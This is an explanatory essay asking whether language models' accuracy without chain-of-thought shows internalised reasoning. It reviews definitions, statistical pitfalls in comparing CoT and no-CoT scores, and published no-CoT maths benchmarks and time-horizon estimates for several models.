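# Whether answers without chain-of-thought reveal internalised reasoning in language models

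## What do chain-of-thought and internalised reasoning mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes a reply one small piece at a time. On hard problems it usually does better when it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these written steps chain-of-thought (CoT). But models also get some hard questions right without writing any steps. Some researchers infer that training has turned a procedure the model used to write out into one that it carries out internally. This is usually called internalised reasoning. Whether the inference holds depends on what happens in a model between the question and the first word of its answer.

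### From question to answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. This arithmetic uses parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model answers. The numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text are called activations, and they change with every input.

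A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the model then takes the whole text so far, including the new token, as the input to its next pass. The model repeats this until the reply is complete.

This loop is why written steps can help. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer can use activations that lower layers computed earlier in the text, but nothing from the layers above it. So if a result emerges only near the top layers, the bottom layers can't use it at the next token unless the model writes it down, which feeds it back in as input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only route from later layers to earlier ones. It also carries little information at a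 time. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits, compared with about 40,960 bits for an internal state of 2,560 numbers, though the larger figure counts storage and the useful content may be far smaller.

Some recent models run some of their layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's Astra model uses this technique, called "recurrent depth", in part of its architecture. This lets the model do more computation between tokens, but apparently not vastly more. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

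Asked for 36 + 59, a model that writes out its steps might produce "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95". When it reaches the tens digit, the carried 1 is already in the text, so the next pass only has to add three small numbers. A model that answers at once writes only "95". The units still determine whether the first digit is an 8 or a 9, so the model has to work that out within its layers before it writes anything.

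The model need not carry the 1 to get the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did this sum and found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other computes the last digit exactly, and their results combine to give 95. Yet when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the sum may involve more than these two paths.

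### Scores without written steps

No-CoT accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it must give the answer at once, with no written steps. Subtract it from the model's accuracy with chain-of-thought on the same questions and the result is the CoT gap. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, for instance, tested GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It scored 91% with written steps and 44% without, a gap of 47 points. (Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4; the figures only illustrate the definition.)

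A model that answers "at once" still takes one forward pass per token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In the multiplication problems that Deng and colleagues used, the median answer was 9 tokens long for two four-digit numbers and 19 for two nine-digit numbers. The model wrote the digits in reverse, units first, so the low digits were already available as a partial result when it produced the high digits, which depend on carries from them. Answers to the word problems needed only 2 tokens. Similar no-CoT scores can therefore rest on quite different amounts of computation.

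### A definition of internalisation

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways of training a model, using the problem 12 × 3 as an example. With no chain-of-thought, the model trains only on questions and answers, and goes straight from 12 × 3 to 36. With explicit chain-of-thought, it also trains on the intermediate step, 6 + 30, and writes it out before the answer. With implicit chain-of-thought, the steps are available during training, but the finished model doesn't write them out.

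The first and the last of these look the same to a user, who enters 12 × 3 and gets 36 in both cases, but their parameters have different training histories. This is the basic difficulty with inferring internalised reasoning from a test score, since the score records only outputs and internalisation depends partly on how the model was trained.

The clearest cases of internalised reasoning are those that researchers produced themselves through training. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with about 246 tokens of written working. They then removed the working a few tokens at a time as training continued. The final model wrote no steps and got 99% of the test problems right, while the same network trained only on questions and answers got none right.

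In the 2023 paper, the researchers described their aim as replacing "horizontal" reasoning, which runs across words, with "vertical" reasoning, which runs up through the layers. They noted that GPT-3 had 96 layers. But removing written steps adds no depth to a forward pass, as Sheffield and colleagues observe, and GPT-2 Small has just 12 layers. Removing the written working also cut the number of passes it had to finish a problem from roughly 265 to 19. The trained network therefore isn't running the old procedure at its old length, with the same steps stacked up through its layers.

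Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, made the idea precise. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let h(θ, x) be the token that the model gives after one pass over the input x. The slow procedure runs the model T times, adds each new token to the text before the next run, and keeps only the last token. Call that last token P(θ, x). Some new parameters θ′, different from θ, internalise the slow procedure if two conditions hold:

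1. h(θ′, x) = P(θ, x) for every input x.
2. Computing h(θ′, x) takes less time than computing P(θ, x), again for every input x.

If the old model writes out the carrying for 36 + 59 and then answers 95, the new model must answer 95 immediately. It must also give the same final answer as the old model on every other input.

The second condition is easy to meet, so all the difficulty is in the first. If one pass over a text of length n takes time r(n), the new model takes r(n), while the old one takes at least r(n) + r(n+1) + … + r(n+T−1). The new model is therefore faster whenever T is above 1.

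In internalisation, both sets of parameters belong to the same kind of network, whereas theorists usually treat distillation as one class of model learning to imitate another. The slow procedure may run the model but not alter it, because otherwise training would count as a slow procedure. If the written working ends on 94, the new model must also give 94, whether or not that is correct.

The definition also doesn't specify how the new model gets its answer. Tsilivis and colleagues informally describe a network that comes to implement the same procedure in far fewer steps, but their formal conditions require only the same outputs, which a different procedure can also produce. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the same answer to 36 + 59 as the carrying method but, as far as anyone can see, doesn't carry.

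No benchmark can show that a model meets this definition, because it requires agreement "for every input". There are 900 million nine-digit numbers, which make about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs to multiply, and GPT-2 Small was tested on 1,000 of them. A perfect score would have been good evidence that errors are rare on pairs of that kind, but it would not have shown agreement on all of them, let alone on other inputs. A single disagreement would refute the claim, and GPT-2 Small fails this strict test because it scored 99%, while the version with written steps scored 100%.

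In one task, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to keep a running total that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. After training had removed the written steps, many networks were nearly perfect on inputs like those in training but much worse on inputs whose totals followed a different pattern. The researchers conclude that these networks did not internalise the procedure in the strict sense. They proved agreement on all inputs only for a heavily simplified one-layer transformer that works out whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones, and nobody has a similar proof for a commercial model.

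The same paper offers a weaker version that fits practice better. It requires only that, over a fixed distribution of questions, the average errors of the fast model and the slow procedure differ by at most a small amount ε. If each answer is either right or wrong, this is a difference in accuracy, which a benchmark can estimate and which closely resembles the CoT gap.

The weaker definition differs slightly from the CoT gap. It compares new parameters that answer at once with *old* parameters that write out their steps, whereas the CoT gap compares one finished model's answers with and without written steps. Someone who has only the finished model has no earlier θ to compare it with, so a small gap is equally consistent with a model that internalised its written steps and one that never needed any. The weaker definition also compares only averages, so two systems could each miss a tenth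 of the questions, with no missed question in common, and still satisfy it with ε at zero.

### Other routes to the same answer

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation inside the model that does not appear in its text, whether or not anyone ever wrote the steps out. Internalised steps are one source of it. Papers use the term differently. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* reserves it for multi-step inference in the model's hidden state, while *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* applies "latent" whenever the model must answer immediately, which describes the test without specifying the mechanism.

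Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activations that represent Dallas being in Texas, which led to others that represent Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activations with ones for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses the middle step, but it is no evidence that the model once wrote "Dallas is in Texas" as a step and later stopped needing to. It may have learned the two facts separately and be able to chain them.

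A model could also give the right answer with no middle step. If the training data contained the exact question and its answer, the parameters might store the pair, and the model would produce "Austin" without going through Texas. Anthropic calls this a "regurgitating" model. Swapping Texas for California inside it would not change the answer, because Texas plays no part in producing it. The presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which researchers call contamination, can lead a model to store answers this way.

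A shortcut can answer more questions than a single memorised answer can, but it still skips the intended steps. Suppose a model only has a strong association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", because texts often mention the two cities together. It correctly names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, however the question is worded. But it also answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the *country* that contains Dallas, which is Washington. Such failures are a practical worry for multi-hop questions, which require a model to chain two or more facts. One example in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). According to that article, earlier studies had found only limited ability on two-hop questions once they excluded successes due to memorisation and shortcuts.

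These categories overlap. A model may have stored the answer to 7 × 8 and still compute 36 + 59. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that removing written steps during training can lead a network to learn a shortcut that works on the training distribution but less well outside it. Such a network was trained in the way the term "internalised reasoning" suggests, but it lacks a procedure that can replace the written one on unfamiliar inputs.

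## What does comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning assume?

Researchers often use no-CoT accuracy to measure something they can't see directly. Ryan Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, for instance, tested how well models solve easy maths problems immediately, as a proxy for their ability to reason without visible steps. That is a claim about what a model can do now. Anyone who concludes that the model has internalised its reasoning is also making a claim about how it came to be able to do this. In full, the argument runs:

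1. The task needs several steps.
2. The model wrote none of them.
3. It answered correctly.
4. So it carried out the steps internally.
5. It can do this because training moved the steps into its parameters.

Greenblatt's proxy doesn't depend on the claim about training. Internalised reasoning does.

### What could go wrong at each step

The claim that the task "needs" several steps has two readings, and the argument fails on one of them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it, and proves that a transformer can't beat this ceiling without the content of its written steps, however it is trained. In one of the paper's test tasks, the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out which of 60 possible rearrangements results from applying them in order. For long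 lists the ceiling is one in 60, the same as guessing. If a task needs *written* steps in this strict sense, no model can reliably solve it without them, so a high no-CoT score would only show that the task didn't need them. The argument therefore requires a weaker reading, in which any reasonable route to the answer takes several operations, each depending on the last, but few enough to fit inside the model's layers.

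List length also mattered when He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer immediately. The networks did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell to the ceiling on longer ones. Networks with more layers stayed above the ceiling on longer lists than those with fewer. Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary benchmarks. Erasing the written steps lowered open models' accuracy by between 52 and 82 points on two sets of competition-style maths problems, which shows that those models relied on their steps, but not that every model must.

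Researchers can also use the CoT gap to choose tasks. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) selected three tasks on which the small model Qwen3-4B scored under 20% without written steps and over 90% with them. One was calendar arithmetic, such as counting the business days between two dates (15% without steps, 93% with them). This is a sensible filter, but it only shows that Qwen3-4B needs written steps for these tasks, and a stronger model might not.

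Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, turned off a model's reasoning setting and began its reply with "Answer:" so that it would answer without writing any steps. Turning off the setting alone may not prevent written reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy in its non-thinking mode from 17% to 43%, but its replies also grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. However, Liu and Williams-King's team warn that removing the reasoning may take some models further from their training than others, so a model forced to answer immediately could fail because the format is unfamiliar.

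The answers also have to be correct more often than guessing would explain, which means well above 10% on ten-option questions. A model can answer correctly without reasoning if the problems were in its training data, which is one reason to generate new problems, as Baherwani and colleagues did.

Even if all of this holds, we can only infer that the model carried out the steps internally. It may have used a shortcut or a different method. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple feature detectors, rather than a single step-by-step algorithm. Tsilivis and colleagues got networks with just one layer to give the final total of a long count without writing the running totals. One layer cannot carry out a long series of successive steps, so those networks must have used another method.

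The claim about training assumes that the model once had to write the steps out, and that training on those steps made writing them unnecessary. The obvious check is to train a second copy on questions and answers alone. In the counting tasks this copy failed, while training with written steps and then removing them often worked, so the steps clearly mattered there. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found the opposite on some of their 40 puzzle tasks. They trained the same model with and without written reasoning, and where the reasoning ended up having little influence on the answer, training without it improved accuracy about as much. On those tasks, better immediate answers would not be evidence that the model had internalised written steps.

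Skill at written reasoning does not automatically carry over to immediate answers either. Some recent models never write text and instead pick from a set of options in a single pass. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes one from TypeSafe AI. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar model, Kev, built once from a base version of Qwen3.5 and once from a version that had learned to think before answering. The version with reasoning training did worse at working out the final state of a process. I would not read too much into this, since both versions then had further training to answer in one pass, but if the skill transferred easily, I would expect the opposite result.

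### A before-and-after test

Most no-CoT results compare one model's accuracy with and without written reasoning. The difference measures how much writing out its reasoning helps the model on those questions. It doesn't show whether the model has learned to do internally what it previously had to write out.

Testing whether training has internalised reasoning requires measuring accuracy with and without written steps, both before and after training, on the same questions and with the same prompts. A copy of the model trained only on answers should take the same tests, to show how much of any change comes from training on written steps.

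Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, used most of this design. They trained models to write reasoning before each action in household tasks, science experiments and software calls. At successive points in training, they compared these reasoned actions with actions the model had to give immediately. Both improved in parallel. A model might do well without reasoning on its training tasks by memorising them, so they also tested it on unfamiliar tasks, where the gap in success between the two also stayed roughly constant.

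They also swapped the model's written reasoning for a passage that supported a different action. Despite the swap, later versions of the model more often chose the action they would have chosen without written reasoning. So later versions relied less on the written reasoning, as one would expect if the reasoning were becoming internal.

But the model may have learned to go straight from the situation to the action, since every training example contained the correct action as well as the reasoning. The researchers give roughly this explanation. When the model chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens) went to the prompt rather than the reasoning. When they stopped training the model directly on the action in some of the examples, it did better on unfamiliar tasks in most of their tests. The main comparison doesn't include a copy of the model trained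 only on answers, so it can't distinguish internalised reasoning from a direct route that the model learned alongside the written reasoning.

### Has the gap closed?

Whether the gap between accuracy with and without written reasoning has shrunk can depend on how the gap is calculated. This complicates treating a shrinking gap as evidence for internalisation and a flat one as evidence against it.

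Take an invented example. Training raises a model's accuracy with written steps from 60% to 80%, and its no-CoT accuracy from 20% to 40%. Here are five ways to summarise the change. (The log-odds of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 60% becomes 0.41 and 20% becomes −1.39.)

| Summary | Before | After | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with steps minus accuracy without | 40 points | 40 points | No change |
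| The same difference in log-odds | 1.79 | 1.79 | No change |
| Accuracy without steps divided by accuracy with | 1/3 | 1/2 | Immediate answers are catching up |
| Errors without steps divided by errors with | 2 | 3 | Immediate answers are falling behind |
| *Old* accuracy with steps minus accuracy without | 40 points | 20 points | Immediate answers are nearing the old written standard |

All five are correct. The last is closest to Tsilivis and colleagues' weaker definition of internalisation. By that measure, the model is halfway to internalisation, though it could have got there by learning the answers directly.

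More elaborate measures have the same problem. Liu and Williams-King's team score how necessary the written steps are from two probabilities: p, that the model gives its answer after its reasoning, and q, that it gives the same answer without it. Their score is (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q), which is near 0 when the steps hardly matter and near 1 when they matter a great deal. Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a single question and q rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The score rises from 0.52 to 0.61, so the written steps look more necessary, even though q has gone from a third of p to half of it.

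In psychology, Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that the probability of a correct response matters only as evidence about some underlying process, so conclusions depend on how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use the example of a 100 km drive, where a 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h but only about 14 if the driver was going 60. Similarly, nobody knows how the extra internal computation a model needs to go from 20% to 40% accuracy compares with what it needs to go from 60% to 80%.

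Some patterns do not depend on the choice of scale. If no-CoT accuracy rose from 20% to 40% while accuracy with written reasoning fell from 60% to 50%, the gap would shrink on every scale that keeps higher scores higher. When both scores rise, it is sensible to state which scale the question calls for and why, and to report the others as well, as Rohrer and Arslan recommend in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. Someone who wants to know what a model can do without visible reasoning may not need the gap, because the no-CoT score already measures this.

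### Ceilings, floors and small gaps

The gap between accuracy with and without written steps can shrink just because accuracy with steps is already near 100% and has little room to rise. If training raises accuracy with steps from 98% to 99% and no-CoT accuracy from 60% to 80%, the gap halves, from 38 points to 19. But errors also halve in both conditions, and the log-odds gap falls only from 3.49 to 3.21.

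Comparisons of accuracy have misled researchers before when scores were near 100%. In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Some experiments found that a harder first target made the blink worse, and others did not. According to *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink*, scores converged near 100% in every experiment that found this difficulty effect and in none of the others.

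A model with no-CoT accuracy near zero can improve a good deal internally before it gets any more answers right. If a task needs four operations and training takes the model from managing one to managing three, its no-CoT accuracy may stay at zero. So tasks with very low no-CoT scores can hide early progress, and tasks with near-perfect CoT scores can exaggerate later progress. The tasks that Liu and Williams-King's team selected have both features, which suits the team's purpose but would make them awkward for tracking how the gap between the two scores changes during training.

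A gap can be small simply because the task never needed written steps. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short had little effect on the model's answer in 18 of the 40 tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, so the answer was in effect fixed before the model began to reason. A gap can also be small because the written steps are bad.

Chance can also produce an apparent change, and testing both conditions on the same questions reduces that risk. The variance of the difference between two scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). Hard questions tend to be hard in both conditions, so the covariance is usually positive, which lowers the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this kind of pairing in general because it improves precision without extra effort.

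For example, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested Qwen3-14B on 500 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 50.4% without reasoning and 76.8% with its full reasoning, a gap of 26.4 points. The standard error of this gap is 2.9 points if the scores are treated as coming from separate sets of questions. If every question the model got right without reasoning was also one it got right with reasoning, the paired standard error would be 2.0 points.

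Pairing also shows which questions changed. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare scores on the same items, counts only the questions on which two conditions disagree. If b questions go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose no-CoT accuracy rises from 20 to 40 out of 100. The statistic is 18.1 if the model kept its original 20 correct answers and gained 20 more, and 6.0 if it lost all 20 and gained 40 others. Both are significant, but the second pattern looks much less like a model steadily internalising a skill. Testing whether the *gap* between accuracy with and without CoT has changed requires calculating each question's gap before and after training and averaging the differences.

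### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish between the rival explanations by changing the questions or interfering with the model. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help, because all the explanations predict correct answers to them.

| Explanation of the correct answers | New questions of the same kind | Longer questions | Changed format | Disrupted intermediate value inside the model |
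|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries out the steps internally | Accuracy holds | Holds up to some length, then falls | Mostly holds | Answer changes to fit the new value |
| It uses a different general method | Holds | Depends on the method | Mostly holds | No effect, unless its own method uses that value |
| It recalls stored answers | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | May fall, even with small changes | No effect |
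| It uses a shortcut | Holds only where the shortcut works | Often falls | Falls if the cue disappears | No effect |
| The task never needed several steps | Holds | Holds, if length adds no steps | Mostly holds | There is no such value to disrupt |

These are tendencies, and some are easier to test than others. New questions are the easiest test and work well for ruling out stored answers. Longer questions are more informative when the extra length adds steps that depend on earlier ones. As expected, He and colleagues' networks solved lists of every length tested when they wrote out steps, but without written steps they failed once the list was too long for their number of layers. However, a drop in accuracy on longer questions doesn't by itself show whether a model had too few layers to finish a real procedure or relied on a shortcut that stopped working.

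Changing the format is the weakest test, since a model can fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplication problems right when answering immediately, but almost none after they inserted lists of irrelevant words before the answer. The model had started producing long outputs instead of short answers.

The most direct test is to change an intermediate value inside the model and see whether its answer changes. Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model answered Sacramento. Finding the value without changing it is weaker evidence. Baherwani and colleagues could predict correct answers from a model's activations, but they caution that the model may not use the information they found there.

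None of these tests bears on the claim about training, which still needs the before-and-after comparison.

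## How much can models solve without written reasoning?

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reports the accuracy of 21 language models on mathematics problems without chain-of-thought. A second post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, used these scores to estimate how long a problem a model can solve immediately, measured by the minutes a human would need to solve it.

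### The problems and the prompt

One set consists of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. An example is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means "divide and round down". −35 × 23 is −805, which becomes −27 after the division and 1,836 after the next multiplication. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. 77 − −56 is 133, and 133 − (−1,901) is 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. The other, 77 − −56, can be worked out at any point before the final subtraction.

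The other set has 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt compiled the set because older collections turned out to be contaminated. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, extracted the problems from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt thinks more than 2% of the listed answers may be wrong.

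Two of the competition problems give an idea of the level. One asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right without writing anything down. It got another problem wrong, which asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. (There are eight.)

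Greenblatt began each prompt with ten solved examples in which the reply was only a number, and told the model to answer in the same way. With Anthropic's models, he could also start the reply with "Answer:", so that the model had to continue from there. Most other companies' models don't allow this, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead, which encourages an immediate answer but doesn't force one.

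### The scores

These are the scores for 13 of the models, with each problem stated once and no filler tokens.

| Model | Arithmetic | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
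| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 10.9% |

When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems, so its CoT gap on this set was 45.4 points. Without written reasoning, it solved about half as many, which is a lot for a model that has only the forward passes needed to write a short number, but far from enough to replace written reasoning.

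The Gemini scores are less reliable than the others. Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response returned with reasoning as wrong. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* notes that the scores could be too low, because the odd format may hurt performance, or too high, because there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the reasoning.

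The two columns rank the models differently. Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 are within half a point of each other on arithmetic, but Qwen3-235B is 11 points ahead on the competition problems. On questions that chain facts together, Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. So reasoning without writing doesn't seem to be a single ability, and anyone who claims that a model has internalised its reasoning should specify which kind of reasoning they mean.

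### From scores to minutes

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard the problems are. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed a measure meant to get around this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls it the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, not how long the model takes, which is usually very short for an immediate answer.

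Greenblatt applied the method to the competition problems as follows:

1. Give each problem a time t, an estimate of how many minutes a person needs to solve it.
2. Have the model answer every problem immediately, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to t.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The parameters h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, log h − log t is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as problems get longer.

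With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If h is 3.5 minutes and β is 1, the model has one-to-two odds of solving a seven-minute problem, or a 33% chance, and two-to-one odds of solving a 1¾-minute problem, or a 67% chance. It would reach 80% only on problems that take less than a minute. This value of β is illustrative but realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

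Greenblatt estimated Opus 4.5's no-CoT horizon at 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The estimate seems to include a modest boost from repeating the problem in the prompt, since Opus 4.5 solved about half of the three-to-four-minute problems when each was given five times.

For comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on maths contests, science questions and programming under METR's usual testing, with doubling times of two to six months. The problems and the human times differ from Greenblatt's, so the ratio between the two horizons is very rough. The no-CoT horizon doubled in nine months, while a horizon that doubles every six months, the slowest rate in METR's range, grows 2.8-fold in that time. On this scale, immediate answers were improving quickly but still falling further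 behind. If models were steadily internalising their written reasoning, one might expect the two horizons to converge, although the choice of scale matters here, as it does for the CoT gap.

### How good are the human times?

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with its reasoning turned on, to estimate how long each of these problems would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Greenblatt considers the estimates roughly reasonable but says that real human times, which were not collected, would be better.

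If Opus 4.5 overestimates all human times by a factor of two, the true horizon is 1.75 minutes rather than 3.5, but the growth rate is unaffected because every model's horizon shrinks by the same factor. Errors that vary with difficulty are worse because they distort the growth rate. If human time actually triples whenever the estimate doubles, the horizon has been tripling every nine months, not doubling.

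A less obvious problem is that Opus 4.5 estimated the times and was also one of the models tested. Its success rate falls smoothly as the estimated times rise, which is some evidence against contamination, since success from memorised answers would not depend on how long a problem takes. But the same curve would appear if the estimates tracked how hard the problems are for Opus 4.5 instead of how long they take students, so the curve can't confirm that the estimates reflect human times.

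Greenblatt also considers estimates below half a minute not very meaningful, and left GPT-3.5 and two small Claude models out of one analysis for this reason. The range from half a minute to 3.5 minutes covers fewer than three doublings, which is a small range for inferring a trend.

METR's own times are more reliable, but some are still estimates. Kwa and colleagues had human times for 148 of 169 tasks, from more than 800 attempts, and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. The longest tasks are expensive to measure, and METR (2026) had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Times also depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code to make the same software fixes. An average adult would presumably need far more than 3.5 minutes for a problem that takes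 an AIME qualifier that long, so the 3.5-minute figure means little unless it is identified as an AIME qualifier's time.

The curve is based on the assumption that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's software data for 26 AI systems without this assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown the same flat stretch in competition mathematics. If there were one, a small gain in ability could lengthen a horizon of a few minutes considerably, and the nine-month doubling time would exaggerate the improvement.

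### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1

GPT-4.1 scored 15.8% on arithmetic and GPT-5.1 scored 15.7%, a comparison that bears directly on internalisation. The percentages fit a run of 600 problems, in which case their scores differ by one problem. Their scores on the competition set are also close, at 20.2% and 20.9%.

Yet GPT-5.1, unlike GPT-4.1, is a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it to work through problems at length before replying, and when it does so it solves far harder mathematics than GPT-4.1. (Greenblatt didn't test either model with written steps on these two sets, so their CoT gaps here are unknown.) If skill at written reasoning moved into a model's parameters as a side effect of practice, GPT-5.1 should have been clearly better at answering immediately, but it wasn't. Little of the improvement in its written reasoning carried over to its immediate answers.

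This is evidence against automatic transfer, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The two models may differ in size, number of layers and pretraining data. If GPT-5.1 is a smaller network, that could have cancelled out a gain from its reasoning training. Answering immediately is also a less natural format for GPT-5.1, which normally reasons first, than for GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage, and this could hide a real gain.

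The scores are also uncertain. With 600 problems, the data are compatible with a true difference of about four points in either direction. Technical details can shift a score by more than that. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues ran the model themselves, and 99.3% on the same problems through a commercial service. A model can also make early internal progress that a score as low as 15% doesn't show.

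GPT-5.2, the next model in the series, scored 25.0% on arithmetic, nine points more than GPT-5.1, and 27.0% on the competition problems, six points more. OpenAI's models did improve at answering immediately, but not at the release where one would most expect it. The jump could have come from more reasoning training, a new base model, or more arithmetic in the training data. Only testing a single base model before and after reasoning training could separate these explanations.

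### Later models

These measurements date from late 2025, and newer models have since superseded the ones in the table. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues generated 1,000 new arithmetic problems using Greenblatt's method. The older models scored about the same as before, with Opus 4.5 at 45.8% and GPT-5.2 at 23.2%. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%, so the test has almost no room left to measure further improvement.

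The two newest scores may be too high. Testers can't write the start of either model's reply, and some models wrote out reasoning despite being told not to. The researchers discarded those responses, and since models do this more often on harder problems, the remaining ones are easier than average. This is a serious concern for Opus 4.6. Its margin of error is 2.4 points, compared with about 1.5 for 1,000 answers, which suggests that more than half of its answers were discarded. The margin for GPT-5.5 suggests that nearly all of its answers were kept, so discarding can't explain its score of 99.8%. Hidden reasoning could explain that score, because GPT-5.5 reasons by default and OpenAI doesn't show users the reasoning text, although the researchers did switch reasoning off through the service they used.

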